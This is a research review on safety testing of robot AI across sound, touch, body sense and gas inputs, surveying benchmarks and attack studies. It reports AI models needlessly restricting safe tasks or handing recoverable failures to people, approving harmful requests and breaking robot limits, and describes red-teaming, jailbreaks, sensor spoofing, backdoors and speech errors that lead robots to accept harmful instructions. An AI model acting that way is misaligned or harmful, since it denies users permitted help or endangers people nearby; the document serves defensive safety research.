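# Safety testing of robots beyond text and images: sound, touch, chemical sensing and body sense

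## Robot senses and how safety tests use them

Embodied AI is artificial intelligence that senses and acts in the physical world through a robot or vehicle, or in a simulation of one. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From bits to atoms*, reserve the term for learned systems whose actions change what they sense next, so a factory arm that repeats a programmed motion is a robot but not embodied AI. Because embodied AI systems move real objects, a mistake can do physical harm before anyone corrects it. Safety tests look for that harm, and most published ones vary the images a robot receives or the text of its instructions. Researchers have done far less testing of robots' other kinds of input, or modalities, such as sound, contact forces, gas readings and measurements of their own joints.

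### A household robot and its signals

Figure 03, a humanoid robot that the company Figure designed for homes and launched in October 2025, has cameras, a microphone, force sensors in its fingertips and sensors in its joints (Robotics and Automation News, 2025). A kitchen where it works might also have a carbon monoxide alarm on the wall.

Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes how three neural networks, running at different speeds, use most of the robot's sensor signals. The slowest, System 2, interprets the scene and a request such as "Carry the bowls to the counter", and passes on a goal in numerical form. System 1 combines that goal with images from the head and palm cameras, fingertip forces and proprioception, the robot's measurement of its own joint angles, hand position, orientation and motion. It outputs a target for every joint 200 times a second. System 0 reads the joint states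 and body motion 1,000 times a second and issues the motor commands that carry out those targets and keep the robot upright.

A fingertip reading can register as little as three grams and change the grip within milliseconds, without the system ever putting it into words. A false joint angle enters through both System 1 and System 0. The microphone is not listed among System 1's inputs, and Figure describes it as hardware for spoken conversation, so a spoken request presumably affects movement through System 2.

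The gas alarm is a separate device, and its warning can reach a robot as a siren or as a message over the home network. Apple's *Get alerts for smoke and carbon monoxide detectors* describes a HomePod speaker that recognizes the sound of an alarm and notifies the owner's phone. A robot could recognize the siren with its microphone, but the warning could then fail in any of the ways that sound sensing can fail. For network messages, Home Assistant (2026), whose software links household devices, gives the example of a smoke detection that flashes the light bulbs for a family member who is hard of hearing. A fixed rule triggers the lights, and a similar rule could halt a robot without using a learned model to make the decision.

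Some robots convert their sensor data into text before choosing an action. In the OM1 robot software, according to OpenMind's *Architecture*, one model captions the camera images, another transcribes the microphone audio, and a third module combines the results with data such as location into a single paragraph. Language models read the paragraph and choose an action. The small model that handles urgent matters should respond in about 300 milliseconds, and the main one in about two seconds. A safety test that gives such a robot a written description of a scene tests the language models but not the captioning and transcription, where errors such as a wrong word or a missing object would arise. On Figure's robot, the same test would also leave out touch and joint sensing.

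### Two routes for speech

A vision-language-action model turns camera images and an instruction, sometimes with other sensor data, into robot movements. Nearly all of these models take the instruction as text. A robot that people talk to therefore needs either a speech recognizer to transcribe the instruction for the model or a model that accepts sound directly.

*Late Breaking Results* (Nan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of giving spoken commands to π0.5, a model from the company Physical Intelligence. In the transcription version, the speech recognizer Whisper writes out the command and π0.5 reads the text. The team's direct version, Speech-π0.5, which appeared in October 2026, keeps only the half of Whisper that analyzes sound. This half produces 1,500 frames of numbers for each command, and a small trained network compresses them into 32 tokens, the units in which π0.5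 takes in language. The team first trained the added parts to reproduce what the original model computes from the same command in writing, then tuned them on robot demonstrations.

The direct version, Speech-π0.5, started moving 109 milliseconds after the speech input, compared with 324 milliseconds for the transcription version, but it was less accurate. Over 500 simulated trials per condition on two sets of tabletop tasks, it completed 89.2% and 86.0%, compared with 95.6% and 95.0% for the transcription version. With accents it had not been trained on, its rates fell to 85.4% and 84.8%. The voices were synthetic and the commands were ordinary benchmark instructions, so these figures measure competence and do not show whether either version is safe.

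The main safety advantage of transcription is that it produces text, which a filter can check before the robot moves and a person can read in the logs afterwards. Speech-π0.5 produces 32 tokens of numbers instead of text. However, a transcript omits tone and hesitation, which *Audio Embodied Intelligence* (Lei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) counts among the clues to whether a speaker is uncertain or in a hurry.

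Robots can also use sounds other than speech. ListenVLA, also from October 2026, takes written instructions and uses the microphone to listen to its surroundings. Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Listen Before Act*, built it on Nvidia's GR00T N1.7 by adding the last two seconds of audio to the images, the instruction and the robot's state. The part of the model that generates movement receives a description of the kind of noise from a pretrained sound network, along with separate measurements of the noise's loudness and how that is changing. The team tested ListenVLA on eight simulated tasks, such as picking the beeping speaker out of three that look identical, or shaking boxes to find the one that rattles.

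ListenVLA completed 66% of these trials. The base model, which had no sound input, still completed 31% because a robot can pick the right box by luck, so the team also ran tests with swapped audio. On a real arm, ListenVLA completed 11, 13 and 9 out of 15 trials in three tasks. In one task, the robot had to keep still until a box beeped, and any earlier movement counted as a failure. This comes close to testing whether a robot obeys an alarm, though the beep did not signal danger.

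### Touch, body sense and gas

A tactile sensor, usually in a fingertip or a patch of skin, detects contact and measures its location and force. *Tactile-Based Robotic Manipulation* (Xiang, Wang and Yuan, 2026) describes the common principle: a soft layer deforms under pressure, and electronics or a small camera behind it convert the deformation into a signal from which software infers the contact. Depending on its design, a sensor may measure the force straight into the surface, sideways drag, twist, the outline of the object, or vibration from sliding. These sensors degrade under repeated contact, and software developed for one often works poorly on another.

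Touch is awkward to add to vision-language-action models because the large vision-language model at their core was trained on internet images and text, which contain almost no information about contact. Some developers retrain the core to treat touch as an input equal to vision and language. Others leave the core unchanged and feed touch data into the smaller module that generates movements. Xiang and colleagues review one systematic comparison in which torque readings helped most when they were fed into this smaller module. A connected sensor may also have little effect on the robot's behavior. In simpler models, appending touch data to the image data can produce a robot that acts on vision alone.

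Some robots use touch to hand objects over safely, letting go when changes in the measured force indicate that the person has a firm hold. *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) defines safety in contact work partly as limits on how hard and how abruptly a robot may press. A robot can stay within these limits only if it measures force reliably, so one wrong reading may cause errors in both the movement and the safeguard.

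Proprioception, a robot's body sense, consists of numerical readings from inside the robot. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Should Vision-Language-Action Models Use Proprioceptive State?*, call it the "least examined and least understood input" in vision-language-action models. Developers feed these readings to models in different ways. π0.5 receives them as text in its prompt, OpenVLA-OFT receives them as numerical tokens alongside the language, and GR00T N1 sends them straight to the module that generates actions. According to *Think Proprioceptively* (2026), most current systems bring the readings in late, tie them only weakly to perception, or omit them. The baseline model in *VLANeXt Family* (2026) follows the earlier OpenVLA and takes no proprioceptive input.

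Researchers have not settled how much body-state readings affect a robot's behavior. Zhao and colleagues varied only the body-state input to π0.5 and measured success on 45 simulated kitchen tasks. The robot succeeded in 54.6% of trials without the input and in 55.7% to 57.7% with a single current reading, depending on how the reading was fed into the model. On longer tasks, success rose from 30.8% to 39.0% when the model received the last eight readings instead of eight copies of the current one. By contrast, the robots in *Do You Need Proprioceptive States in Visuomotor Policies?* (2025) relied so heavily on body readings that they overfitted to the training movements, and removing the input raised average success at unfamiliar heights from 0% to 85%.

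A false joint angle might therefore barely affect one model but cause another to fail, so a test of one model is weak evidence about another that uses proprioception differently. Even when the model receives no proprioception, the robot still relies on it, because a lower-level controller such as Figure's System 0 needs it.

Gas sensors typically contain a material whose electrical properties change when certain molecules reach it. A household alarm compares one such measurement with a threshold. An electronic nose uses an array of gas sensors, each sensitive to several substances, and software classifies their combined response. Neither is a standard input to vision-language-action models. *COLIP-2* (2026), from the company Scentience, links gas readings to odor words and images so that a robot can identify which object in view a smell probably comes from, but it does not generate movements.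 In *Chasing Ghosts* (2026), a drone finds a chemical source from gas readings alone, using a special-purpose navigation system.

### Error, fault and attack

A sensor reading can be wrong because of ordinary error, a fault or an attack. Ordinary error occurs when a healthy sensor reaches its limits, as when a running tap drowns out a word. A fault is an abnormal condition in the device, such as a worn fingertip or a joint sensor that has lost its calibration. In an attack, an adversary may spoof or jam the sensor. Spoofing uses physical means to make a sensor report something false, without touching its software. Jamming, as *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) defines it, disrupts or blocks the genuine signal.

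Engineering standards distinguish errors from faults, but research papers use the terms more loosely. In ISO 26262, a road-vehicle standard on malfunctions, an "error" is the wrong value that a fault produces. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) assigns hardware, calibration and software problems to that standard. It assigns interference from the environment, such as fog, to ISO 21448, which covers systems that perform inadequately although every part works as built. The paper uses "fault" for both categories, so it helps to check what a given study means by "error" or "fault".

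A wrong sensor reading seldom shows whether an attack or a random error caused it. Feng and colleagues note that a hostile laser pulse and an unlucky reflection can lead to the same misperception with lidar, a laser distance sensor. *Systemization of Knowledge* (2025) adds that deliberate faults, at least those in a device's built-in software, are often so precise and intermittent that statistical detectors struggle to tell them from natural disturbance. The main difference is timing, because an attacker can wait for a dangerous moment, such as when the robot is carrying a pan of hot oil, while random errors occur regardless of the danger.

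Researchers use perturbations, which are controlled changes to a robot's sensor input, to imitate real disturbances and see how the robot's behavior changes. The changes can be random or chosen by an adversary. Random perturbations give an idea of how the robot performs on average, provided the noise is realistic. Adversarial perturbations can show that a damaging input exists, but not how likely anyone is to produce it.

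Most robots also use sensor fusion, which combines readings from several sensors into one estimate or decision. Fusion can override a single bad reading, but it can also let that reading distort the combined result. A cross-modal attack exploits the relation between inputs, or uses one input to corrupt what the system concludes from another.

### Task failure and unsafe behavior

If a robot's fingertip sensors give meaningless readings and it stops with the cup still on the table, it has failed its task but harmed nobody. Because a robot can fail without causing harm, *ForesightSafety-VLA* (Lyu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) sorts trials into four outcomes: safe success, unsafe success, safe failure and unsafe failure. In an unsafe success, a term *SafeStage* (2026) also uses, the robot does what the instruction asked but does it dangerously.

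In simulation, robots often complete a task while breaking a safety rule. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) rescored standard tasks against rules on matters such as contact force, displaced objects and tilted cups. Fifteen models completed more than 90% of their tabletop trials but broke a rule in 18% to 28% of them. In a set of kitchen tasks, 38% to 56% of the successful trials included a violation. The rules are strict (pushing a neighboring object by more than 5 millimeters counts), so these are not injury rates. Models can also rank differently on safety than on task success. GR00T-N1.7 beat OpenVLA-7B by almost 25 points on task success, but 72.0% of its trials were free of violations, compared with 77.4% for OpenVLA-7B.

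Many experiments on sound, touch and body sense, including those on Speech-π0.5 and ListenVLA, record only whether the robot completed its task. If the success rate falls when an input is perturbed, that is evidence that the input affects the robot's behavior, but it doesn't show whether anyone would have been harmed.

### Coverage and the kinds of study

Safety evaluation coverage is the share of a system's inputs, and of the conditions on those inputs, for which someone has tested for unsafe behavior. For example, the models in Lyu and colleagues' benchmark receive camera images, language and proprioception. The benchmark varies the scene, the wording and the images but not the proprioceptive readings, so it does not cover faulty joint sensors, even though every trial includes joint readings. Both this benchmark and *SafeVLA-Bench* penalize excessive contact force, but they treat force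 as an outcome that the simulator measures rather than an input that the testers falsify, so a force category does not imply coverage of touch.

Red-teaming extends test coverage toward the worst case by deliberately searching for inputs that make a system behave unsafely. Testers usually report an attack success rate, the share of trials in which an attack has its intended effect. That effect may be a dangerous movement or merely a failed task, so two attacks with the same 80% success rate can differ greatly in how dangerous they are.

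Researchers study the less tested inputs in several ways. Counts of existing benchmarks can show which inputs their designers chose to vary, but not how any robot would behave. Paired tests give a model the same instruction in speech and in text to isolate the effect of the spoken form. Laboratory work on sensors, often done without a robot, can prove that a physical influence falsifies a reading. Simulated sensor errors show how a control model responds to a false reading, whether or not anyone could produce that reading on real hardware. Experiments on several senses at once can show which input prevails when two disagree, and whether one makes up for the loss of another. Observations of physical robots, including incident reports, establish that something happened outside a simulator, but usually cover too few cases to give a rate.

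## Which inputs surveys and benchmarks cover

Surveys and benchmarks can indicate which robot inputs researchers have tested. *Safety in Embodied AI*, a May 2026 survey of more than 500 papers, lists attacks on robot perception in tables arranged by sense. None of the 97 entries in its tables of adversarial and sensor attacks concerns touch, smell or joint angles.

### Attacks by sense

| Sense | Entries | Share | Main targets |
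|---|---|---|---|
| Vision | 29 | 30% | Camera-based recognition, detection and tracking |
| Spatial perception | 28 | 29% | Lidar, depth estimation, 3D maps |
| Motion and positioning | 20 | 21% | Satellite positioning (6), radar (6), inertial sensors (4), ultrasonic rangefinders (4) |
| Hearing | 15 | 15% | Speech recognizers (9), speaker verifiers (3), both (3) |
| Several senses | 5 | 5% | Mostly camera and lidar together |

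The totals depend slightly on how entries are classified and which ones are included. Ultrasonic rangefinders measure distance by detecting sound echoes, so classifying entries by physical signal would raise the count for hearing from 15 to 19. The survey also has a separate table of backdoors, which are hidden triggers planted in a model during training. Including those attacks brings the total to 110, with 38 for vision and 16 for hearing. Neither change adds an entry for touch, smell or joint sensing.

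The 15 hearing entries date from 2015 to 2024, and ten are from 2020 or earlier. All cover attacks on software that transcribes speech or checks who is speaking, and the datasets listed for them are speech recordings, with no robot trials. These entries are weak evidence about a robot that feeds sound straight into its control model, as Speech-π0.5 does. The survey also includes a 2026 study by Steinberg and Gal, in which short spoken warnings stall a robot's language model, but lists it in the table on cognition instead of under hearing.

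Outside the tables, the survey mentions touch and force only in passing. "Tactile arrays" appear in a closing discussion of open problems, in a list of sensors that outside interference can manipulate. The survey mentions force when discussing mechanical limits and handing objects to people, but only as something the robot applies or a person feels. It has nothing on smell or gas. Its overview of perception includes "proprioceptive sensing" in its stated scope, but the closest entries are the four on inertial sensors, which measure a machine's orientation and motion but not its joint angles.

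Another table covers attacks on robot control. Of its 30 entries, 15 target vision-language-action models, 8 through the images, 5 through the instruction and 2 through both. None of the 15 falsifies the joint readings or contact forces that some such models also receive.

Eleven other entries in that table are labeled "state", meaning the numbers that describe a simulated robot and its surroundings. Eight of them used MuJoCo, a physics simulator in which a walking robot's state is mostly joint angles and speeds. These attacks are probably the closest the survey comes to tests of body sense, but the label is loose. One of the 11 perturbs camera images, and some train an opponent to provoke a failure without altering any reading.

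### Limits of the count

Survey authors choose which senses get their own heading. The survey Feng and colleagues published in September 2026 divides sensor attacks into four groups: cameras, lidar and depth sensors, inertial and satellite positioning, and touch and force. It has a heading for touch but not for hearing, and the opposite is true of the May survey. Neither has a heading for gas.

Their short passage on touch states that tampering with a tactile sensor's signals or communication links can corrupt the feedback a controller relies on, and that neighboring elements in some sensor arrays interfere with one another. It describes both as adversarial, although interference between elements is a property of the device and needs no attacker. It reports no measured effect on a robot.

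Some relevant work also belongs to sensor security, a field whose papers may not mention AI. The May survey drew on that field for its 20 entries on motion and positioning, but it does not list the published laboratory attacks on tactile sensors, so an empty row in its tables doesn't prove that no research exists. The survey also predates Speech-π0.5 and ListenVLA, which both appeared five months later.

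Household robots may be poorly covered even where there are many entries. Of the 28 spatial entries, 17 used the road-driving datasets KITTI, nuScenes or both. Many entries also measure only whether a perception model misclassifies or misses an object, and don't check for unsafe behavior.

### What current benchmarks feed to a model

Detailed results are available for two recent benchmarks. *EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model chooses a safe response to a pictured situation. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) presents ASIMOV-2.0, a set of Google DeepMind tests based on hospital injury reports and robot safety limits.

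Four others appear in the surveys or in Cui and colleagues' review of related work. SafeAgentBench and AGENTSAFE give agents hazardous tasks, and SafeRelBench focuses on dangers from how objects are placed. RedVLA is a red-teaming method for vision-language-action models. The table also includes ForesightSafety-VLA, the benchmark by Lyu and colleagues.

| Benchmark | What the model receives | Size or content | What is scored |
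|---|---|---|---|
| EmbodiSafety, single images | One image and a written instruction | 1,092 tasks | Type of response, grasp of the risk, next action |
| EmbodiSafety, sequences | Two to eight images in order and a written instruction | 540 tasks | The same, plus whether to recover alone or call a person |
| ASIMOV-2.0, injuries | Written scenario | 319 scenarios | Likely injury, its severity, effect of an action |
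| ASIMOV-2.0, video | Video of 5 to 10 seconds | 287 videos | Injury risk, last moment to intervene |
| ASIMOV-2.0, constraints | Image and written limits of the robot | 164 pairs | Whether the model points at a forbidden object |
| SafeAgentBench | Task instructions | Explicit, abstract and long-horizon hazards | Safety of the planned task |
| AGENTSAFE | Images and hazardous instructions | Adversarial scenarios | Safety in perception, planning and execution |
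| SafeRelBench | Images and instructions | Hazards in spatial relations | Safety during the process |
| RedVLA | Images and instructions | Red-teaming trials | Unsafe behavior |
| ForesightSafety-VLA | Images, instructions and joint readings | Varied scenes, wording and images | Safe and unsafe success and failure |

Only the last benchmark gives the model a reading from the robot's body, and it never falsifies that reading. No benchmark in the table tests responses to sound, touch or gas. Feng and colleagues list 11 academic benchmarks, including SafeAgentBench and AGENTSAFE, and describe none as testing those inputs or joint sensing.

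Unlike most of the others, RedVLA uses a real robot as its test environment, according to *Safety in Embodied AI*, which credits it with exposing failures that simulation-only tests miss. A physical trial involves real contact and real joint sensors, but RedVLA still attacks the vision and language inputs.

One likely reason for the focus on images is that dangerous scenes are hard to stage. Cui and colleagues used a video generator to depict accidents that would be unsafe or impractical to set up, and Jindal and colleagues did the same for their images and videos. These generators can show a knife pointing at someone's hand, but they do not produce the fingertip forces or joint readings that a robot holding the knife would record.

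### Results from EmbodiSafety

Cui and colleagues show a model a single image and have it choose between proceeding, refusing, asking for missing information and proceeding under stated precautions. Sequences of images add two more choices, recovering from a failure without help and calling a person. A separate AI model judges whether the answer identifies the actual danger and proposes a workable next step. The main score counts only answers that pass every applicable check.

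The table gives results for seven of the 16 models the team compared. The two right-hand columns show how often a model given image sequences approved a harmful request and how often it refused, questioned or restricted a safe task.

| Model | Fully correct, single images | Fully correct, sequences | Harmful requests approved | Safe tasks restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 56.1% | 61.5% | 0.0% | 42.1% |
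| GPT-6 Astra | 55.8% | 57.2% | 1.3% | 26.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 50.3% | 57.4% | 2.5% | 40.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 48.5% | 60.9% | 1.3% | 36.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 51.5% | 52.8% | 2.5% | 31.6% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 24.1% | 26.9% | 5.1% | 22.8% |
| RoboBrain 2.0 7B | 19.6% | 9.6% | 83.5% | 1.8% |

The leading general-purpose models almost never approved a harmful request, and many of their errors came from excessive caution. RoboBrain, a model designed for robots, rarely restricted a safe task but approved more than four fifths of the harmful ones.

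Among sequences that called for precautions, GPT-6 Astra proposed inadequate handling in 27.1% of those where it had identified the risk and chosen the right type of response. Claude Opus 5.5 unnecessarily handed 22.2% of recoverable failures to a person. In a home, these handoffs would mostly be a nuisance, but a robot that stops and waits while holding something heavy may create a new hazard.

The scoring seems fairly robust. The AI judge agreed with a human consensus on 93.7% of a sample of answers about single images and 93.0% for sequences. Replacing it with either of two other judges changed the scores of five models by at most 1.5 percentage points. More uncertainty comes from using artificial scenes and from not having a robot carry out the answers.

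Cui and colleagues also removed inputs to see how much each one mattered. GPT-5.6 Sol got 50.3% of the single-image tasks fully right with both image and instruction, 32.3% with the instruction alone, and 13.2% with the image alone. On sequences, it did better with the images alone (30.7%) than with the instruction alone (22.2%). Shuffling the earlier images lowered its score from 57.4% to 44.4%, so the model was evidently using the order of events.

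These figures show that a list of a benchmark's inputs is not a reliable guide to which ones it tests. GPT-5.6 Sol reached nearly two thirds of its full score on single-image tasks without seeing the images. The same could happen with touch or joint readings, and only a trial that removes or changes the input would reveal it. Removing an input is a milder test than falsifying it, because a model may notice that a picture is missing but has no such cue when the picture is wrong.

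### Text, images and video in ASIMOV-2.0

Jindal and colleagues compared how well models recognize danger in text and in video. Given written scenarios, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 picked the most likely injury from four options with an average accuracy of 92.3%. With video, accuracy was 40 percentage points lower for GPT-5 and 27 points lower for Claude Opus 4.1. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a smaller drop.

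The comparison suggests that changing the input has an effect, but it doesn't isolate that effect. The team filtered the written and video sets separately, and 193 of the 287 videos show no realistic injury, including some that are deliberately confusing. Part of the gap could therefore come from harder items. A stricter design would present each event as both text and video and compare the answers pair by pair.

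In the image tests, a model reads a robot's limits, such as the heaviest load it can lift, and points at objects that the robot may handle. Models broke the stated limits in 38.6% to 75% of these tests. All the models date from September 2025 or earlier, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones. The team also trained a Google robotics model on only 200 additional examples, and it broke the limits less often than any of the major models.

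ASIMOV-2.0 also covers touch in one prompt without using any touch data. The prompt includes the line "My gripper has sensitive skin-like sensors" and forbids contact with anything hot from friction. The accompanying picture shows a glowing, smoking climbing rope. When asked to point at permitted items, the model pointed at the hottest part of the rope.

That is a real safety error, but it concerns how the model reads a rule and a picture. The test has no temperature or force signal that could be noisy, late or false. The model must also judge an object's weight from its appearance, whereas a physical robot could also use the load on its joints once it starts to lift. A good score on such items would not show whether the robot reacts correctly to temperature and force signals.

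### A coverage grid for one robot

In a kitchen with a carbon monoxide alarm connected to the home network, the household robot described earlier has five inputs: camera, microphone, fingertip force, joint readings and the gas alarm. These form 10 pairs, 10 groups of three, 5 groups of four and 1 group of all five, for a total of 26 combinations.

In the grid below, "varied" means at least one benchmark from the table changes the input, or both inputs of a pair, and scores safety. "Received" means the model gets the input or the pair, but the benchmark doesn't change the joint readings. The diagonal shows each input alone.

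| | Camera | Microphone | Fingertip force | Joints | Gas alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Camera** | Varied | None | None | Received | None |
| **Microphone** | | None | None | None | None |
| **Fingertip force** | | | None | None | None |
| **Joints** | | | | Received | None |
| **Gas alarm** | | | | | None |

The benchmarks cover one of the five single inputs and none of the 10 pairs under the stricter standard. Under the looser standard of "received", *ForesightSafety-VLA* covers one pair, camera and joints. No benchmark covers any of the 16 larger combinations under either standard.

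The grid omits written instructions because people talk to this robot. Adding text as a sixth input would give 57 combinations of two or more inputs, including 15 pairs, and several benchmarks would cover the image-text pair. EmbodiSafety, for instance, attaches more than one instruction to 290 of its 351 single images. A robot that takes typed commands would therefore look better covered than an otherwise identical robot that takes spoken ones.

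Filling every cell is unrealistic. If each input can go wrong in three ways, through ordinary error, a fault or an attack, the 10 pairs require 90 kinds of test, and all 26 combinations of two or more inputs require 1,008. These counts leave out how large the error is, when it occurs and what the robot is doing at the time.

An equal number of tests for each input would also be a poor goal, because robots do not depend on their inputs equally. A low-level controller needs joint readings all the time, so an error in them can affect any movement. Fingertip force matters only during contact, but that includes holding a knife or touching a person. Anyone within earshot can make sounds that a microphone picks up. A gas alarm may never sound during a robot's working life, and many robots are not connected to one, so they may not need gas tests at all.

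Severity also varies, and Feng and colleagues grade it from S1 to S5. S1 is a detectable anomaly in data or a model that does not affect the task. At S2, task performance suffers but the robot makes no unsafe movement. S3 covers limited unintended motion that stays within set safety limits, can be stopped and causes no injury or damage. S4 includes a breach of those limits, an imminent risk of harm or a minor injury. S5 means death, severe injury or comparable irreversible harm.

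On this scale, a misheard word that makes the robot fetch the wrong cup is S2. A false joint angle that swings the arm beyond its permitted space is at least S4. For the gas alarm, a false warning that only halts the robot is S2, while a missed warning that ends in a death is S5. A single "gas" test could check for false warnings and leave missed warnings untested.

Feng and colleagues recommend reporting the worst consequence that testers can reproduce under stated conditions, and labeling projected outcomes separately. This matters most for the empty cells, where every severity estimate is still a projection. High exposure or severity is a reason to test an input soon, but not evidence that robots currently fail on it.

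### The case against testing inputs only in isolation

Even if every input had its own test, pairs of inputs would still need testing. Feng and colleagues argue that separate tests give limited evidence of how a system combines its inputs or settles conflicts between them. A model can behave safely in a text-only test and still misread a safety sign when someone has tampered with its view. Attackers can also disturb one input and leave the others plausible, so the system has to decide which to rely on.

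*Safety in Embodied AI* describes DejaVu, a timing attack on vehicle perception that delays genuine sensor data. Delaying the lidar by one frame reduced a standard score for 3D object detection by 88.5%. Testing the camera or the lidar alone would not reveal the problem, because the error is in the timing between them.

Testing one sensor at a time can also hide the side effects of a fix. The same survey cites 2022 research on models that combine camera and lidar data, which found that training a model to resist attacks on one sensor can make it more vulnerable to attacks on the other. A developer who tested only the first sensor would see an improvement and miss the added vulnerability.

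Single-input tests are still useful. If a robot fails when its joint readings and camera disagree, the developer needs to know how it handles a false joint reading alone before attributing the failure to the combination of inputs. Feng and colleagues object to relying only on isolated tests and want evaluations to measure which input dominates and how the robot resolves conflicts between inputs, under both natural noise and deliberate manipulation.

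In LIBERO-Plus, a benchmark that disturbs the inputs of vision-language-action models, some models' performance dropped less when the wording changed than when the images changed. The visual changes may have been stronger, or the task may have depended less on the words, so this result doesn't prove that those models ignore language. A fair comparison has to match the strength of the disturbances, preserve the meaning and account for how much each input contributes to the task. Comparisons between speech and text come unusually close to meeting these conditions, since the same sentence can reach a model in either form.

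## Experiments comparing spoken with written instructions

Some paired experiments compare a typed request with a spoken one. Others compare a correct transcript with one that contains a speech recognizer's mistake. The underlying request is the same in both versions, so a consistent difference between the responses must come from its form, not its difficulty or danger. Ordinary speech and recognition errors can change what a model does even without an attacker.

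*SpeechGym* (2026) is a training environment for voice agents, assistants that listen to a caller and act through software tools. It presents the same tasks in speech and in text, with the same tools and scoring. The agent used a misheard value, such as a wrong digit in a zip code, in 32% of spoken runs, compared with 2% of written ones. Tool errors rose from 26% with written instructions to 42% with spoken ones, and runs in which the agent kept repeating a failed tool call rose from 18% to 29%.

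Latif, Sandu and colleagues (2026), in *Great Listeners, Poor Decision-Makers*, cite a larger gap. On 278 customer-service tasks, a text-only agent succeeded in 85%, while voice agents managed 31% to 51% with clean audio and 26% to 38% in realistic acoustics. Although the tasks were the same, the agents were different, so weaker models behind the voice agents may explain some of the gap between text and clean audio. The further drop in realistic acoustics is better evidence about the effect of sound, because both sets of results come from voice agents.

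### Danger in the words and danger in the voice

*VoxSafeBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, April 2026) applies the paired design to safety. The benchmark tests speech language models, which take in audio without a separate transcription step. It has 22 tasks in English and Chinese on safety, fairness and privacy, divided into two tiers.

In Tier 1, the words are harmful, and each model receives them as text, clean audio and more varied audio. In Tier 2, the transcript is harmless, and the danger comes from who is speaking, how they sound or what is happening around them. For example, it is safe to tell an adult how to replace a ceiling light bulb, but a child who asks needs a different answer. The team checked that every Tier 2 transcript was harmless when read alone.

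The models were Qwen3-Omni, Mimo-Audio, Kimi-Audio, GPT-4o-Audio, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro, plus versions of Qwen3-Omni and Mimo-Audio that reason before answering. A language model judged the open-ended answers. On the tasks that depended most on judgment, it agreed substantially with two other AI judges and three people (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement).

In Tier 1, models were sometimes less safe with text than with speech. All the models mostly refused plain harmful requests. Under jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get around a model's safeguards, the models tended to give long, detailed unsafe answers to text and more often gave short refusals to audio. They also did worse with text when users directly asked for harmful actions through software tools. The team attributes this to models trying harder to be helpful in text, which is plausible but untested.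 The paper's general claim that safeguards weaken in speech therefore rests mainly on the Tier 2 results.

The table shows the Tier 2 safety awareness rate, the share of responses that took the danger into account. The last column instead gives accuracy on a yes-or-no task about unsafe surroundings. For the bottom row, the team wrote the cue out in words, such as "The speaker is a child", gave it to three text models and kept the safest result.

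| Model | Child's voice | Agitated speaker | Impaired speaker | Child nearby | Other background cue | Unsafe surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mimo-Audio, reasoning | 2.0% | 0.0% | 11.3% | 6.5% | 6.9% | 56.8% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 0.5% | 0.0% | 12.6% | 0.5% | 8.8% | 27.0% |
| Qwen3-Omni, reasoning | 18.5% | 1.3% | 25.9% | 49.3% | 13.8% | 56.0% |
| GPT-4o-Audio | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.7% | 0.0% | 2.8% | 39.5% |
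| Gemini 3 Flash | 49.3% | 20.0% | 40.3% | 32.8% | 33.4% | 53.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 39.5% | 16.3% | 76.1% | 42.5% | 50.9% | 66.3% |
| Cue written out (text models) | 92.5% | 88.8% | 100.0% | 99.5% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

GPT-4o-Audio answered every request in a child's voice as it would have answered an adult. Gemini 3 Pro took account of slurred or otherwise impaired speech about three quarters of the time, but of a child's voice only two times in five. Fairness and privacy followed a similar pattern, with worse results when the voice or the background carried the deciding information. (One further task has a second speaker talk over the user with a hostile instruction, which makes it a test of injected speech.)

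Failure to detect the child or the slurring can't explain the whole gap. When the team asked the models about these cues directly, using the same recordings, most recognized them much more often than they had acted on them, especially the cues involving children.

The gap is probably still larger than the effect of speech alone. Of the three text models behind the bottom row, only Gemini 3 Pro is also among the audio models, and keeping the safest of the three results makes the text baseline safer. Writing "The speaker is a child" also points the model to the one fact that matters, while a model given a recording has to notice the child's voice among everything else in the sound.

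*Almost Human, Except When It Matters* (2026) reports a tighter comparison. Each system received either the audio or its own transcript of that audio, with the same model and the same choice of actions. Across 23 systems, access to the audio lowered the rate of unsafe actions by 12 percentage points and did not increase needless caution. So when the voice carries a warning, a model that receives the audio tends to act more safely than the same model reading the transcript. The four leading systems still acted unsafely 15 percentage points more often than human volunteers, with an uncertainty range of 2 to 27 points.

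This complicates the choice between transcribing speech for a robot's planner and using a model that processes audio directly. With transcription, the planner receives the words of a child's request but not the voice. A direct audio model receives the voice too but, judging by VoxSafeBench, often makes little use of it.

Newer systems seem to have the same weakness. *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen* (Bartelds, Bianchi and Zou, 2026) tested four production systems, including OpenAI's GPT Realtime 2 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, on tasks where words and delivery both carry meaning. As the title suggests, the systems did not reliably take delivery into account. *Safety for Whom?* (2026), on wearable assistants, likewise reports that models do not reliably adapt to voices that suggest a vulnerable speaker.

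### When the transcript is wrong

A robot that relies on transcription has a more basic problem, because its planner may receive the wrong words. *When Robots Mishear Us* (Jia and Lemon, August 2026) combined simulated recognition errors with two existing safety benchmarks for embodied AI, SafeAgentBench and POEX. POEX tests whether harmful instructions can get a robot's language model to produce a plan that the robot could execute. The paper found that recognition errors can lead models to accept and carry out harmful instructions. Some errors preserved the structure of the meaning but made the instruction more ambiguous in harmful ways.

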